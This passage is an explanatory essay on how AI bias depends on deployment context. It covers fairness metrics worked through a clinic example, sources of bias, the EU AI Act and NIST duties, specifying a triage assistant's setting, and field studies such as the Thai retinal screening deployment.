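# Contextual Factors in AI Bias and How to Examine Them from Several Perspectives

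## What it means for AI bias to depend on context

AI bias is a tendency of an AI system to treat some groups of people worse than others without a good reason. Researchers have documented it in software that scores criminal defendants, ranks job applicants, recognises faces and transcribes speech. Faulty data sometimes cause the bias and are a common first explanation for it. Bias also depends on the deployment context, because a model affects people only within one. That context includes several things: the decision being made, the people who use the system, the people it affects, the institution, the place and the time. The affected population is everyone whose treatment may change because of the system, and it often includes people who never use it. A model that treated groups fairly in one context may treat them unfairly in another, even if its code stays the same.

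Suppose two clinics in the same town buy a model that predicts which patients will miss their next appointment. Half of each clinic's patients live on the North side, a short walk away, and half live on the South side, at the end of an unreliable bus line. One clinic phones every patient the model flags and offers a free ride. The other books a second patient into the flagged patient's slot, and if both turn up, the flagged patient waits. South-side patients miss more appointments, and the model flags more of them at both clinics. At the clinic that offers rides, help therefore goes roughly where people need it. At the clinic that double-books, reliable South-side patients wait more often than equally reliable North-side patients.

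### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a model's predictions with what is true and puts each person in one of four cells. These counts are invented, cover 1,000 patients from each side of town, and are the same at both clinics. "Would miss" means would miss if the clinic did nothing.

| Patients | North side | South side |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss, flagged (true positives) | 60 | 180 |
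| Would miss, not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 120 |
| Would attend, flagged (false positives) | 90 | 140 |
| Would attend, not flagged (true negatives) | 810 | 560 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition the system is meant to detect. Here the condition is missing the appointment, and the base rate is 10% for North-side patients and 30% for South-side patients. The selection rate is the share of the group that the model flags, which is 15% in the North and 32% in the South. The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged that the model flags anyway, which is 10% in the North (90 of 900) and 20% in the South (140 of 700). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, which is 60% in the North (90 of 150) and 44% in the South (140 of 320). The false positive share is the share of the whole group that is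 wrongly flagged, which is 9% in the North (90 of 1,000) and 14% in the South (140 of 1,000). The model looks worse for the South by the false positive rate and worse for the North by the false discovery rate, though both rates are calculated correctly.

Which figure matters depends on what the clinic does when the model flags a patient. The taxi clinic fails patients who needed a ride but weren't flagged. The model misses 40% of these patients on each side of town (the false negative rate), so by this measure it is equally accurate for both sides. The double-booking clinic harms patients when the model flags those who would have come anyway, and among such patients, the model is twice as likely to flag those from the South side.

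The four-fifths rule, a standard screening test from US employment law, can give the wrong result for both clinics. It signals possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. In an example from *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026), 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit, so the ratio is 74% and the rule raises a signal. At the taxi clinic, the benefit is being flagged. The North side's rate is only 47% of the South side's, so the rule signals possible discrimination even though patients with equal need get equal help. At the double-booking clinic, the benefit is not being flagged. 68% of South-side patients and 85% of North-side patients avoid a flag, so the ratio is exactly 80% and the rule raises no signal. Raghavan and Kim warn developers that the ratio has never been the legal definition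 of discrimination and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive.

### Biased against what standard

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in treatment, error or outcome, whether or not it is justified. The 17-point gap between the two selection rates is a disparity, and part of it arises because South-side patients miss more appointments. An unwarranted disparity is a difference that remains between people who are alike in the need, risk or merit that the decision is meant to be based on.

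Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, turn this into a formula. They average the gap in treatment among people without the condition and the gap among people with it, weighting each by the share of the population it describes. In the clinics, 20% of all patients would miss the appointment. The gap in flags is 10 points among those who would attend and zero among those who would not, so the unwarranted disparity is 10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2, or 8 of the original 17 points.

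The same economists applied the measure to 595,186 bail cases in New York City. They trained an algorithm on the defendants whom judges had released, gave it no information on race, then had it make a recommendation in every case. When set to release 73% of defendants, as the city's judges did, it recommended release for white defendants at a rate 10.4 percentage points higher than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential to miss court or face a new arrest, the gap was still 7.9 points, which Arnold and colleagues call an "unwarranted disparity" in the working-paper version. Nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to 268 judges and extrapolated from the most lenient ones, who release almost everybody. The taxi clinic would face a version of this problem, since a free ride changes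 who turns up.

Whether people count as alike, however, depends on the qualification used to compare them. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) calls this the choice of a reference qualification and illustrates it with the US Supreme Court case Griggs v. Duke Power. The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer, so an economist who holds education fixed finds no discrimination. But among employees equally able to do the job, Black workers fared worse, partly because discrimination in schools had kept them from earning diplomas. The Court found discrimination, noting that the diploma had no bearing on ability to do the work. According to the paper, economists have tended to study the direct effect of group membership, while sociologists and legal scholars have long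 studied how unfairness accumulates across schools, employers and courts.

Their own experiment shows how much this can matter. Hiring managers rated three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs: white-sounding names with work histories typical of white applicants, Black-sounding names with those same histories, and Black-sounding names with the histories that earlier hiring discrimination would have produced. Résumés with both Black-sounding names and altered histories scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below the white-named ones, even though the researchers had told the managers where the difference in experience came from. Changing only the name affected the ratings very little, so an audit that varied only the names would have missed most of this gap.

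*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives another description of the Duke Power case, in which the hiring practices had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity, but had no racial bias. (The paper uses "disparity" only for a causal effect with a bias somewhere along its path, which is narrower than the sense used here.) Each account applies a different standard to the same facts.

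Bias is a systematic departure from a reference standard, so a claim of bias is incomplete unless that standard is specified. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, imagine a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. The car may be unbiased relative to the statistics of Pittsburgh traffic but is clearly biased relative to those of the whole United States, where its makers intend to sell it. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, find "deviation from a standard" too broad a definition, since it would make every crime a bias. They follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in requiring that the violated standard be one of symmetry, such as equal treatment of groups or a match between an estimate and the thing estimated. Their refinement seems right, but it leaves open which symmetry ought to hold. Statisticians usually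 take bias to mean systematic error, while economists usually take it to mean unequal treatment of comparable people. Discrimination lawyers often mean unequal outcomes that a policy cannot justify, and sociologists and ethicists usually mean an injustice that a statistically accurate system may perpetuate.

Researchers use the word "bias" to mean very different things. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 articles that mention bias. The 18 topics they kept after checking the results include discrimination and fairness, but also the tuning of neural network parameters and the correction of a "bias field" in brain scans. Some of this research treats bias as a setting to adjust. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020)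 notes that technical researchers often equate bias with discrimination, or measure bias without asking whether discrimination has occurred. Anyone told by a vendor that a product has passed a bias test should ask which of these the vendor tested for.

### Where bias enters

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the oldest classification of bias in computing, which sorts bias into three types by when it arises. They use the word in its moral sense, calling a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This excludes random faults and consistent errors that lead to no unfair result. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes older than the system, such as a firm's long habit of promoting men. Technical bias comes from constraints and choices in the design. For example, a screen with room for only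 ten names favours whoever the sorting rule puts in the first ten. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, perhaps because the population has changed or because the users differ from those the designers expected.

An examiner can often find technical bias by inspecting the software and its documentation. Preexisting bias also leaves traces in the model, but recognising them requires some knowledge of the institution's past. Emergent bias arises only when the system is used. Danks and London distinguish two forms of it. Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside its intended setting, as when a rural clinic adopts software designed for the resources of a research hospital. Interpretation bias arises when users misread an output. For example, a "surveillance value" might mean that a person is probably doing something suspicious, or only that the system is unsure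 who the person is.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, divide the same subject more finely, into seven sources of harm along the life cycle of a machine learning system. Some are much easier to detect in the laboratory than others.

Learning bias is the type most visible in a model's errors. It arises when a choice in training widens gaps in performance. For example, when engineers compress a model to save memory, it may lose more of what it learned about rare cases than about common ones. Comparing the model before and after compression will show this. Aggregation bias is the use of a single model for groups that need different treatment. It also shows in the model's errors, provided the tester knows which groups to separate. In a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, general-purpose language tools could mistake a local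 rapper's lines for aggression, and it took people from the community to notice.

Representation bias arises when the development data underrepresent part of the population. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and classifiers trained on it did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from India and Pakistan. A laboratory can measure this imbalance, but whether it is a problem depends on where people will use the classifier. Data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly. Evaluation bias is the corresponding fault in the test set. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of one common face benchmark and 4.4% of another, so a system could perform badly on them and still score well overall. Examining the model alone cannot reveal this fault, so the examiner has to compare the benchmark with the people the system will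 be used on. This is one reason to run a live pilot, as Amsterdam did with a model for welfare applications.

Historical bias persists even when the data are accurate. Models that learn word meanings from a decade's newspapers link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the newspapers did. A test can detect this association in the model, but the harm depends on whether the model is used to sort job applications or to help a historian study the newspapers.

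Measurement bias is harder to catch because it affects the test data as well as the model. It arises when a measurable quantity is a poor proxy for what it is meant to represent. Risk tools for the courts use arrests as a proxy for crime, but police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. A US health algorithm used past spending as a proxy for medical need. If the test data contain the same proxy, a model can pass by predicting it perfectly. Correcting the bias starts with knowing how the records were produced.

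Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it, so it cannot be found by examining the model alone. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a tool for predicting future crime that courts also use to help set the length of sentences.

### Five ways to leave the context out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that capable engineers overlook so much of this context because they describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore whatever surrounds it, a habit that serves computer science well elsewhere. The paper identifies five traps that follow from this habit.

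The framing trap is to examine only part of the system that has to be fair. A developer may guarantee that a risk score, used with certain thresholds, keeps the racial gap in treatment below a set limit. In most places, though, the score is a recommendation to a judge. If judges sometimes override it, the thresholds actually applied change, and if they override it more readily for one group, the guarantee may not hold.

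The portability trap is the mistake of applying a solution in a setting it was not made for. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project. The equipment failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how they metered and paid for electricity. Selbst and colleagues expect similar problems even when a solution moves from one court district to another.

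The formalism trap is the assumption that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. When a résumé screen wrongly rejects a candidate, the candidate loses the chance at the job, while a wrong acceptance adds one more interview for the employer. When a court tool wrongly labels a defendant dangerous, the defendant may stay in jail. Mathematics cannot determine which error deserves more weight in each setting.

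The ripple effect trap is to forget that a new tool changes the people around it. Judges have at least seven recognised reasons for imposing a sentence, including deterrence, rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public. A risk score rates only how dangerous someone is, and judges who see that score every day may come to give the other reasons less weight.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer to a problem must involve technology. Bail tools, for example, predict whether defendants will fail to appear in court. Selbst and colleagues ask whether failure to appear is, in practice, a proxy for being poor. If it is, help with transport or childcare might do more than any prediction to get defendants to court.

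### Bias that travels with the model

Selbst and colleagues call it a category error to describe a technical tool as fair or unfair apart from its social setting. Evidence on speech recognition is difficult to reconcile with the strongest reading of that claim. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) recounts how Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on speech from Black and white Americans. They used 19.8 hours of recordings from five US cities, matched on the speakers' age and gender. According to the abstract reproduced by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, the average word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per word spoken, was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain it. The researchers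 traced it to the acoustic models, which turn sound into likely speech units.

A recogniser carries a fault of this kind into every setting where it is used. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that dialect gaps persist in recent systems, with OpenAI's Whisper more accurate on North American accents than on British or Australian ones. Researchers and companies that use a recogniser's output as a first draft inherit the gap. One laboratory with a good set of recordings can find such a fault for every later buyer, so it would be wasteful to make each hospital and call centre find it again.

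So context does not settle everything. The central test establishes a disparity in error, but how much harm follows still depends on the use. A wrong word in a music search wastes a few seconds. In a medical note it may do much more harm, and a clerk who checks the note against the recording may or may not catch it. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) distinguishes internal validity, whether a model's behaviour stems from its intended design, from external validity, whether its performance holds up across other populations and conditions. Central testing is strong on internal validity, but it can only sample the populations and conditions that external validity covers. A speech recogniser that passes on five accents may still fail on a sixth that is common in one town.

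### Matching the response to the source

Suresh and Guttag describe two colleagues with what looks like the same problem. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She collects more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A co-worker finds that his model for hiring laboratory technicians rates women lower than men. He also collects more examples of women, but his model doesn't change. More data helped the medical model because its original data included too few women. The hiring model was trained on ratings from human assessors who had marked women down, so more ratings from the same assessors added more data with the same bias.

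Collecting more data addresses representation bias, but this assumes the labels are sound. Measurement bias calls for a better proxy or better annotation, often with help from people who know how the records were made. Additional data does little about historical bias, even when it is accurate, though a team may deliberately over- or under-sample so that the model does not learn the old pattern. Aggregation bias calls for a model that accounts for group differences, and requiring predictions to be independent of group membership would work against this. Learning bias calls for a different training objective. Evaluation bias calls for new test data, results broken down by subgroup, and measures chosen with the people affected. For example, police may want a predictive tool to miss nobody, while residents may care more about how often it wrongly names one of them.

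Deployment bias is the hardest to treat, because judges, managers and institutional rules all affect how a prediction becomes a decision. Interfaces that show uncertainty may help users weigh a score against what else they know. Sometimes it is better to change the action a score triggers. For example, the double-booking clinic could telephone flagged patients and keep their slots for them, rather than collect records for years and retrain its model every month.

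## Describing the setting in which a system will be used

The taxi clinic and the double-booking clinic ran the same model, but choosing the right error rate for either one required knowing how its staff responded to a flag. An examiner needs to write this down before testing starts, because once results exist, it is tempting to describe the setting in whatever way makes the results look acceptable.

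In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day. A triage nurse talks to each patient for a few minutes, measures blood pressure and other vital signs, types a short note and sets an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The hospital is thinking of buying a triage assistant, a program that reads the note and the measurements and suggests a level. About 30 of the 200 patients need an interpreter, and at night interpreters are available only by telephone.

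### What to write down

The assistant suggests an urgency level to help decide which patient sees a doctor next. The hospital could leave that decision to its nurses, or hire another nurse for the busiest hours. It could also buy the assistant and show its suggestion only when it is more urgent than the nurse's own level. The assistant could then move patients forward but never back, so a suggestion that is too low would do little harm unless nurses start to treat the absence of a suggestion as reassurance. Each alternative is a possible comparison case, the arrangement against which an examiner judges the system's effect.

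The description should then include who sees the output and what they may do with it. Here the nurse sees the suggestion and can change it, but the software requires a typed reason for every change, so agreeing is quicker on a crowded evening. Doctors see only the final level and can't tell whether a nurse or the program chose it.

Patients never use the assistant, but it affects all of them because they share a queue, and moving one person forward makes somebody else wait. The affected population therefore includes patients whom the assistant rated correctly and those who give up and go home.

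A level that is too low (undertriage) can leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. Overtriage, where the level is too high, can delay other patients, but how much depends on the hour, and at four in the morning it may delay nobody.

Finally, the setting will change. More patients have breathing problems in winter, new nurses join who have never triaged without the assistant, and the vendor updates the model. The description therefore needs a date and a list of events that would make it obsolete.

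Staff should record what people do, which may differ from the protocol. In *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, Schwartz borrows a distinction from linguistics between prescriptive accounts, which set out correct usage, and descriptive accounts, which record actual usage. Under the hospital's protocol, nurses may have to choose a level before looking at the suggestion, but few will manage this if the suggestion appears as soon as they save the note.

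### From a vague worry to something observable

An examiner must still work out from these facts what to measure. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a process for doing this. Context specification turns the concerns of people in a setting into constructs, which are named and defined properties that evaluators can measure through observable signs. Without it, they argue, evaluators may blame or credit the model for effects of workload and incentives, or trust measures that look rigorous but no longer represent what they are supposed to.

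The team begins by finding out who should take part, what the system is for, how people might use it in practice, what constrains them, which documents and logs exist, and which rules apply. At the hospital, the team collects the staffing rota, the triage protocol, the vendor's manual and past incident reports. Holmes and colleagues suggest that a language model can summarise such documents and propose topics for discussion. Documents rarely mention informal workarounds and time pressure, so the team usually has to ask people about them.

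The next step is elicitation through interviews, workshops or surveys. Suppose a night nurse says the assistant "won't be fair to people who don't speak English". When the team asks for an example, the nurse explains that telephone interpreting is slow and notes on those patients tend to be short.

The team then systematises the concerns it has heard by grouping them, dropping some and defining the rest. The nurse's worry could be about longer waits, wrong levels or brusque treatment. The team settles on wrong levels and defines the "undertriage gap" as the share of urgent patients needing an interpreter who get too low a suggestion, minus the same share among urgent patients who don't need one. Holmes and colleagues want such definitions to be precise, neutral and unambiguous, so that different readers understand a result in the same way. "Language discrimination" would be a poor name because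 it presumes the result. The team still has to define "urgent", because a panel of senior nurses might identify different patients as urgent than later hospital admissions would suggest.

Next, the team writes down a linking mechanism, a plausible path from the system's behaviour to the outcome. Here, a telephone interpreter leads to a shorter note that omits symptoms, so the assistant suggests a lower level and a hurried nurse accepts it. The team writes out each link because any of them could be wrong.

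Finally, the team makes a preliminary choice of indicators and decides where to look for each one. It can check the middle of the chain with a computer test, by cutting old notes on English-speaking patients to the length of notes taken through an interpreter and seeing whether the suggested level falls. Such a test can't show whether nurses accept the lower level at two in the morning, so someone has to observe the system in use or run a realistic simulation.

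A rough calculation at this stage can prevent a useless trial. If a tenth of the patients who need an interpreter are urgent, the hospital sees about 90 such patients in a month. If the assistant rates nine of them (10%) too low, the margin of error on that rate is about six percentage points either way. Six months of data would reduce it to about two and a half points.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. Their four sample concerns also apply to the hospital. The indicators in the last column are new.

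| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Minutes per patient, including typed reasons |
| Do employees rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | Share of deliberately wrong suggestions that nurses accept in a simulated shift |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Whom incident reports name when a nurse followed a wrong suggestion |
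| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Undertriage gap; change in waiting time by need for an interpreter |

The process produces a Context Brief, a short document that also lists open questions. One open question in the rail example is whether the software records when staff overrule its rankings. The hospital should ask its vendor the same question about the assistant before signing, because without that record nobody can later tell how often nurses disagreed with it.

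### What the law and official frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this description compulsory for high-risk systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026, the date many guides still give, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but if they are meant for public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

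Article 10(4), which the Omnibus left unchanged, concerns the data used to build and test a system. As quoted in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, it requires the data to take into account what is particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use. For the triage assistant, the geographical setting might include local diseases, and the behavioural setting how nurses write notes. The duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says this purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A manual that says only "adult emergency departments" gives the hospital little assurance about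 notes taken through a telephone interpreter. It would help the hospital to have its own conditions written into the documents before it buys.

Article 27 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Before first use, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect of most listed high-risk systems on fundamental rights. So must firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's online copy, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, gives six elements:

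- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people likely to be affected "in the specific context"
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes and must send the results to the national market surveillance authority. Under Recital 96 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the relevant information is not limited to the provider's instructions, so the hospital can't simply copy the vendor's manual.

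The Omnibus rewrote two paragraphs of Article 27. Deployers may now cross-refer to their data protection impact assessment or paste in parts of it, and the EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire template that allows for this. Copies of the article in which paragraph 4 says that one assessment "shall complement" the other are out of date. The European Parliament and Council also added Article 4a, which lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data won't serve, and they must delete the data afterwards. The article does not require deployers to carry out these checks.

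The six elements of Article 27 include neither alternatives to the system nor a plan for measurement. The main US framework is stronger on both. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the Map function, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should document the system's intended purpose, types of user and prospective settings (Map 1.1), and how people will use and oversee its output (Map 2.2). They should also examine the financial and other harm that errors could cause (Map 3.2), and the likelihood and size of each impact (Map 5.1). After mapping, they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead, including whether they need AI at all. Under the Measure function, they should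 then gather evidence of how the system performs in conditions similar to deployment. NIST also expects organisations to repeat the mapping as the context changes.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, so anyone citing the framework on these subjects should check which version is in force.

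### Cost, comparability and convenient framing

Describing every setting separately takes substantial resources. Holmes and colleagues call for a team with technical, measurement, participatory and "translational" skills, which many organisations lack. They also call for internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date. Schwartz, one of the three, concedes elsewhere that descriptive methods have so far been hard to scale. The method also has no results yet, because the rail operator is hypothetical and the paper leaves trials under real staffing and budget limits to future work.

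Systems also become harder to compare. If one hospital measures differences in undertriage by language and another measures waiting times by age, a regulator can't tell which system is fairer, and a third hospital choosing between the two products learns little from either measurement.

A more troubling objection is that the organisation writing the description usually wants to use the system. The organisation can omit an inconvenient group or pick a weak comparison case. It can also write that "the nurse makes the final decision", which is formally true but makes every error look like the nurse's. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that office politics can limit what people are willing to say and record.

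Templates partly address the objection about cost. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out key elements for a model template, and Article 27 of the Act lets a deployer rely on earlier assessments "in similar cases". A hospital group could write one description and have each site change only what differs. However, sites may declare themselves similar to save work, which could lead the organisation into the portability trap.

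Shared core tests help with comparison and save money. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, consider the hardest case, a model sold for so many uses that its provider can't know the context. They propose that providers study how design choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply, while deployers evaluate the system closer to its users. They still consider a general assessment by the developer a useful first guide for later users, and they want any duties scoped to avoid overburdening small organisations. For triage, every vendor could test its system on the same set of patient notes, including the shortened ones, and each hospital would add only the tests that depend on its own staff and patients.

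Outside review is the main protection against a description framed to suit its writer. NIST notes that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. In the EU, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents held by the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. But Article 27 requires the deployer only to notify the authority, not to get its approval before using the system, so a slanted description could go unread for years. It would be safer for the hospital to have an outsider and some of the affected patients amend the description before testing, and to keep the dated version so that later changes are visible.

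Templates and shared tests make the work affordable for a hospital like this one, though a small clinic may manage only the main entries. The hospital's full specification fits on a page:

| Entry | Triage assistant, version of 1 March |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which patient sees a doctor next; the assistant suggests a level and the nurse sets it |
| Comparison cases | Nurses alone; assistant shown only when its level is more urgent than the nurse's |
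| Users | Nurses see the suggestion and must type a reason to change it; doctors see only the final level |
| Affected people | All 200 daily patients, about 30 of whom need an interpreter; people who leave unseen |
| Conditions | Crowded evenings; telephone interpreters at night |
| Errors | Too low: a seriously ill patient waits. Too high: others wait, mostly at busy hours |
| Suspected mechanism | Interpreted notes are shorter, so suggestions are lower and hurried nurses accept them |
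| Construct | Undertriage gap between urgent patients who need an interpreter and those who don't |
| Test on records | Shorten old notes and compare the suggested levels |
| Evidence from use | Six months of suggestions, final levels and waiting times, plus observation of night shifts |
| Unknown | Whether the software logs suggestions that nurses change; who decides which patients were urgent |
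| Outside reviewers | A senior nurse from another hospital; two former patients who needed interpreters |
| Decision to inform | Whether to begin a trial, and in which of the two display modes |
| Rewrite when | The vendor updates the model, the interpreter service changes or a nearby emergency department closes |

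## Learning from users, affected people and the history of the setting

The hospital's specification is based on one night nurse's account of short notes taken through telephone interpreters. Six months of records could show whether there is an undertriage gap, but not its cause, which determines the remedy. The hospital needs a better telephone line if calls keep dropping, or more staff at night if nurses skip questions because every answer takes twice as long.

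Sometimes the records show no disparity. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine a company with a reputation for not hiring women. Only strong women apply, and the company deliberately accepts women and men at equal rates. A model trained on its past decisions will learn a higher standard for women, yet its acceptance rates will look equal. Two of the three authors work for a firm that develops a competing kind of audit, which compares applicants with the local population. That comparison would show that few women apply, but somebody would have to ask women who didn't apply to learn that the company's reputation put them off.

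### Watching people work

In a contextual inquiry, a researcher sits beside people as they work and asks about their actions as they happen. People forget their own workarounds or think them too trivial to mention, so asking on the spot often gets a better answer than an interview a week later. At the hospital, the researcher would note when the interpreter joins the call, what the patient says that the nurse doesn't type, and whether the nurse reads the suggestion before choosing a level.

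The researcher should choose shifts that cover busy and quiet hours, include both new and experienced nurses, and visit more than one site if possible. If a manager picks the nurses, the sample will probably include too many confident ones. Afterwards the researcher writes up each case as a sequence of steps, separates what happened from what it might mean, and marks every departure from the protocol. If the same departure recurs at several sites, the researcher should check the records to count how often it happens, and also look for cases that don't fit the pattern.

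Nurses may follow the protocol more closely while someone is watching, so early visits tend to be the least typical. An observer in a clinic doesn't meet the people who didn't come. A few dozen observed cases can show that a problem exists, but not reliably how often it occurs.

A well-known example in medical AI comes from Thailand, where about 200 retinal specialists served some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Diabetic retinopathy is a disease of the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process could take ten weeks. Google had built a deep learning system that detected signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

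In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used a deep learning system for eye screening. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces to observe screenings and interview the nurses. A separate study measured the system's accuracy at the same time.

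Google's AI for detecting diabetic blindness rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hardest on those who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

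Measuring accuracy on usable images would not have revealed any of this. The rejection rate alone would also have been hard to interpret, because human readers reject images too. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. The same article gives a medical reason for referring patients with ungradable images: about half of them have significant eye disease. So the Thai nurses who thought a follow-up visit unnecessary may sometimes have been wrong. Much of the burden came from the rule that patients had to travel if their image was rejected. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed this rule during the study, so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel.

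The system's accuracy in Thai clinics was more encouraging. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a trial of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening disease, against 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image, and both had a specificity of about 95%. These figures exclude people whose eyes staff could not photograph. The researchers warned that large screening programmes must take workflow and local conditions into account. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

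In October 2024, Google announced that partners in India and Thailand would seek regulatory approval for the model and aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. Google (2025) reports that the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by February 2025.

### Asking people about it

Observation shows what people do, but interviews can also uncover their reasons, their hopes and what happens out of the researcher's sight. Several Thai nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings of eye images, and they hoped to use the system's results to prove themselves right. "They don't believe us," one said. A nurse who wants the system's support against a doctor may be slow to question its results, and an examiner could not learn of this motive from a log of when the nurse and the system agreed.

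Qualitative researchers usually choose people whose experiences are likely to differ (purposive sampling) or ask participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). They rarely sample at random. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, used both methods to recruit 33 AI practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Snowballing helped them reach several people on the same team, but many participants worked on language technologies. At the hospital, snowballing from one nurse would probably reach her friends on the night shift.

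Interviewers need to hear from people on both sides of a decision. In Pennsylvania, researchers spoke to both child welfare workers and parents about a screening tool. The hospital should therefore interview patients who needed an interpreter, including some who left before seeing a doctor. Community organisations may reach these patients better than a letter in English. The interpreter for the interviews should come from outside the hospital, since a patient may hesitate to criticise the telephone service through one of its own staff.

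Questions about a particular occasion work better than requests for opinions. "Tell me about the last time you changed the suggested level" will usually produce a story with details that the interviewer can check. If asked "Do you trust the assistant?", people may say yes to be polite. Researchers often stop when new interviews add nothing new, but this is sensible only if they have recruited widely. Ten day-shift nurses, for example, may all give the same answers because none of them has seen a problem that occurs at night.

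Interviews can mislead when people misremember, protect their jobs or guess what the interviewer wants to hear, so it helps to compare their accounts with other evidence. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners and compared their accounts with public reports, policy documents and earlier research. The practitioners described organisations that put speed before ethical reflection. Their accounts are useful evidence of how people inside the industry explain bias, but they can't show what it is like to be affected by it.

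### Checking that two readers see the same thing

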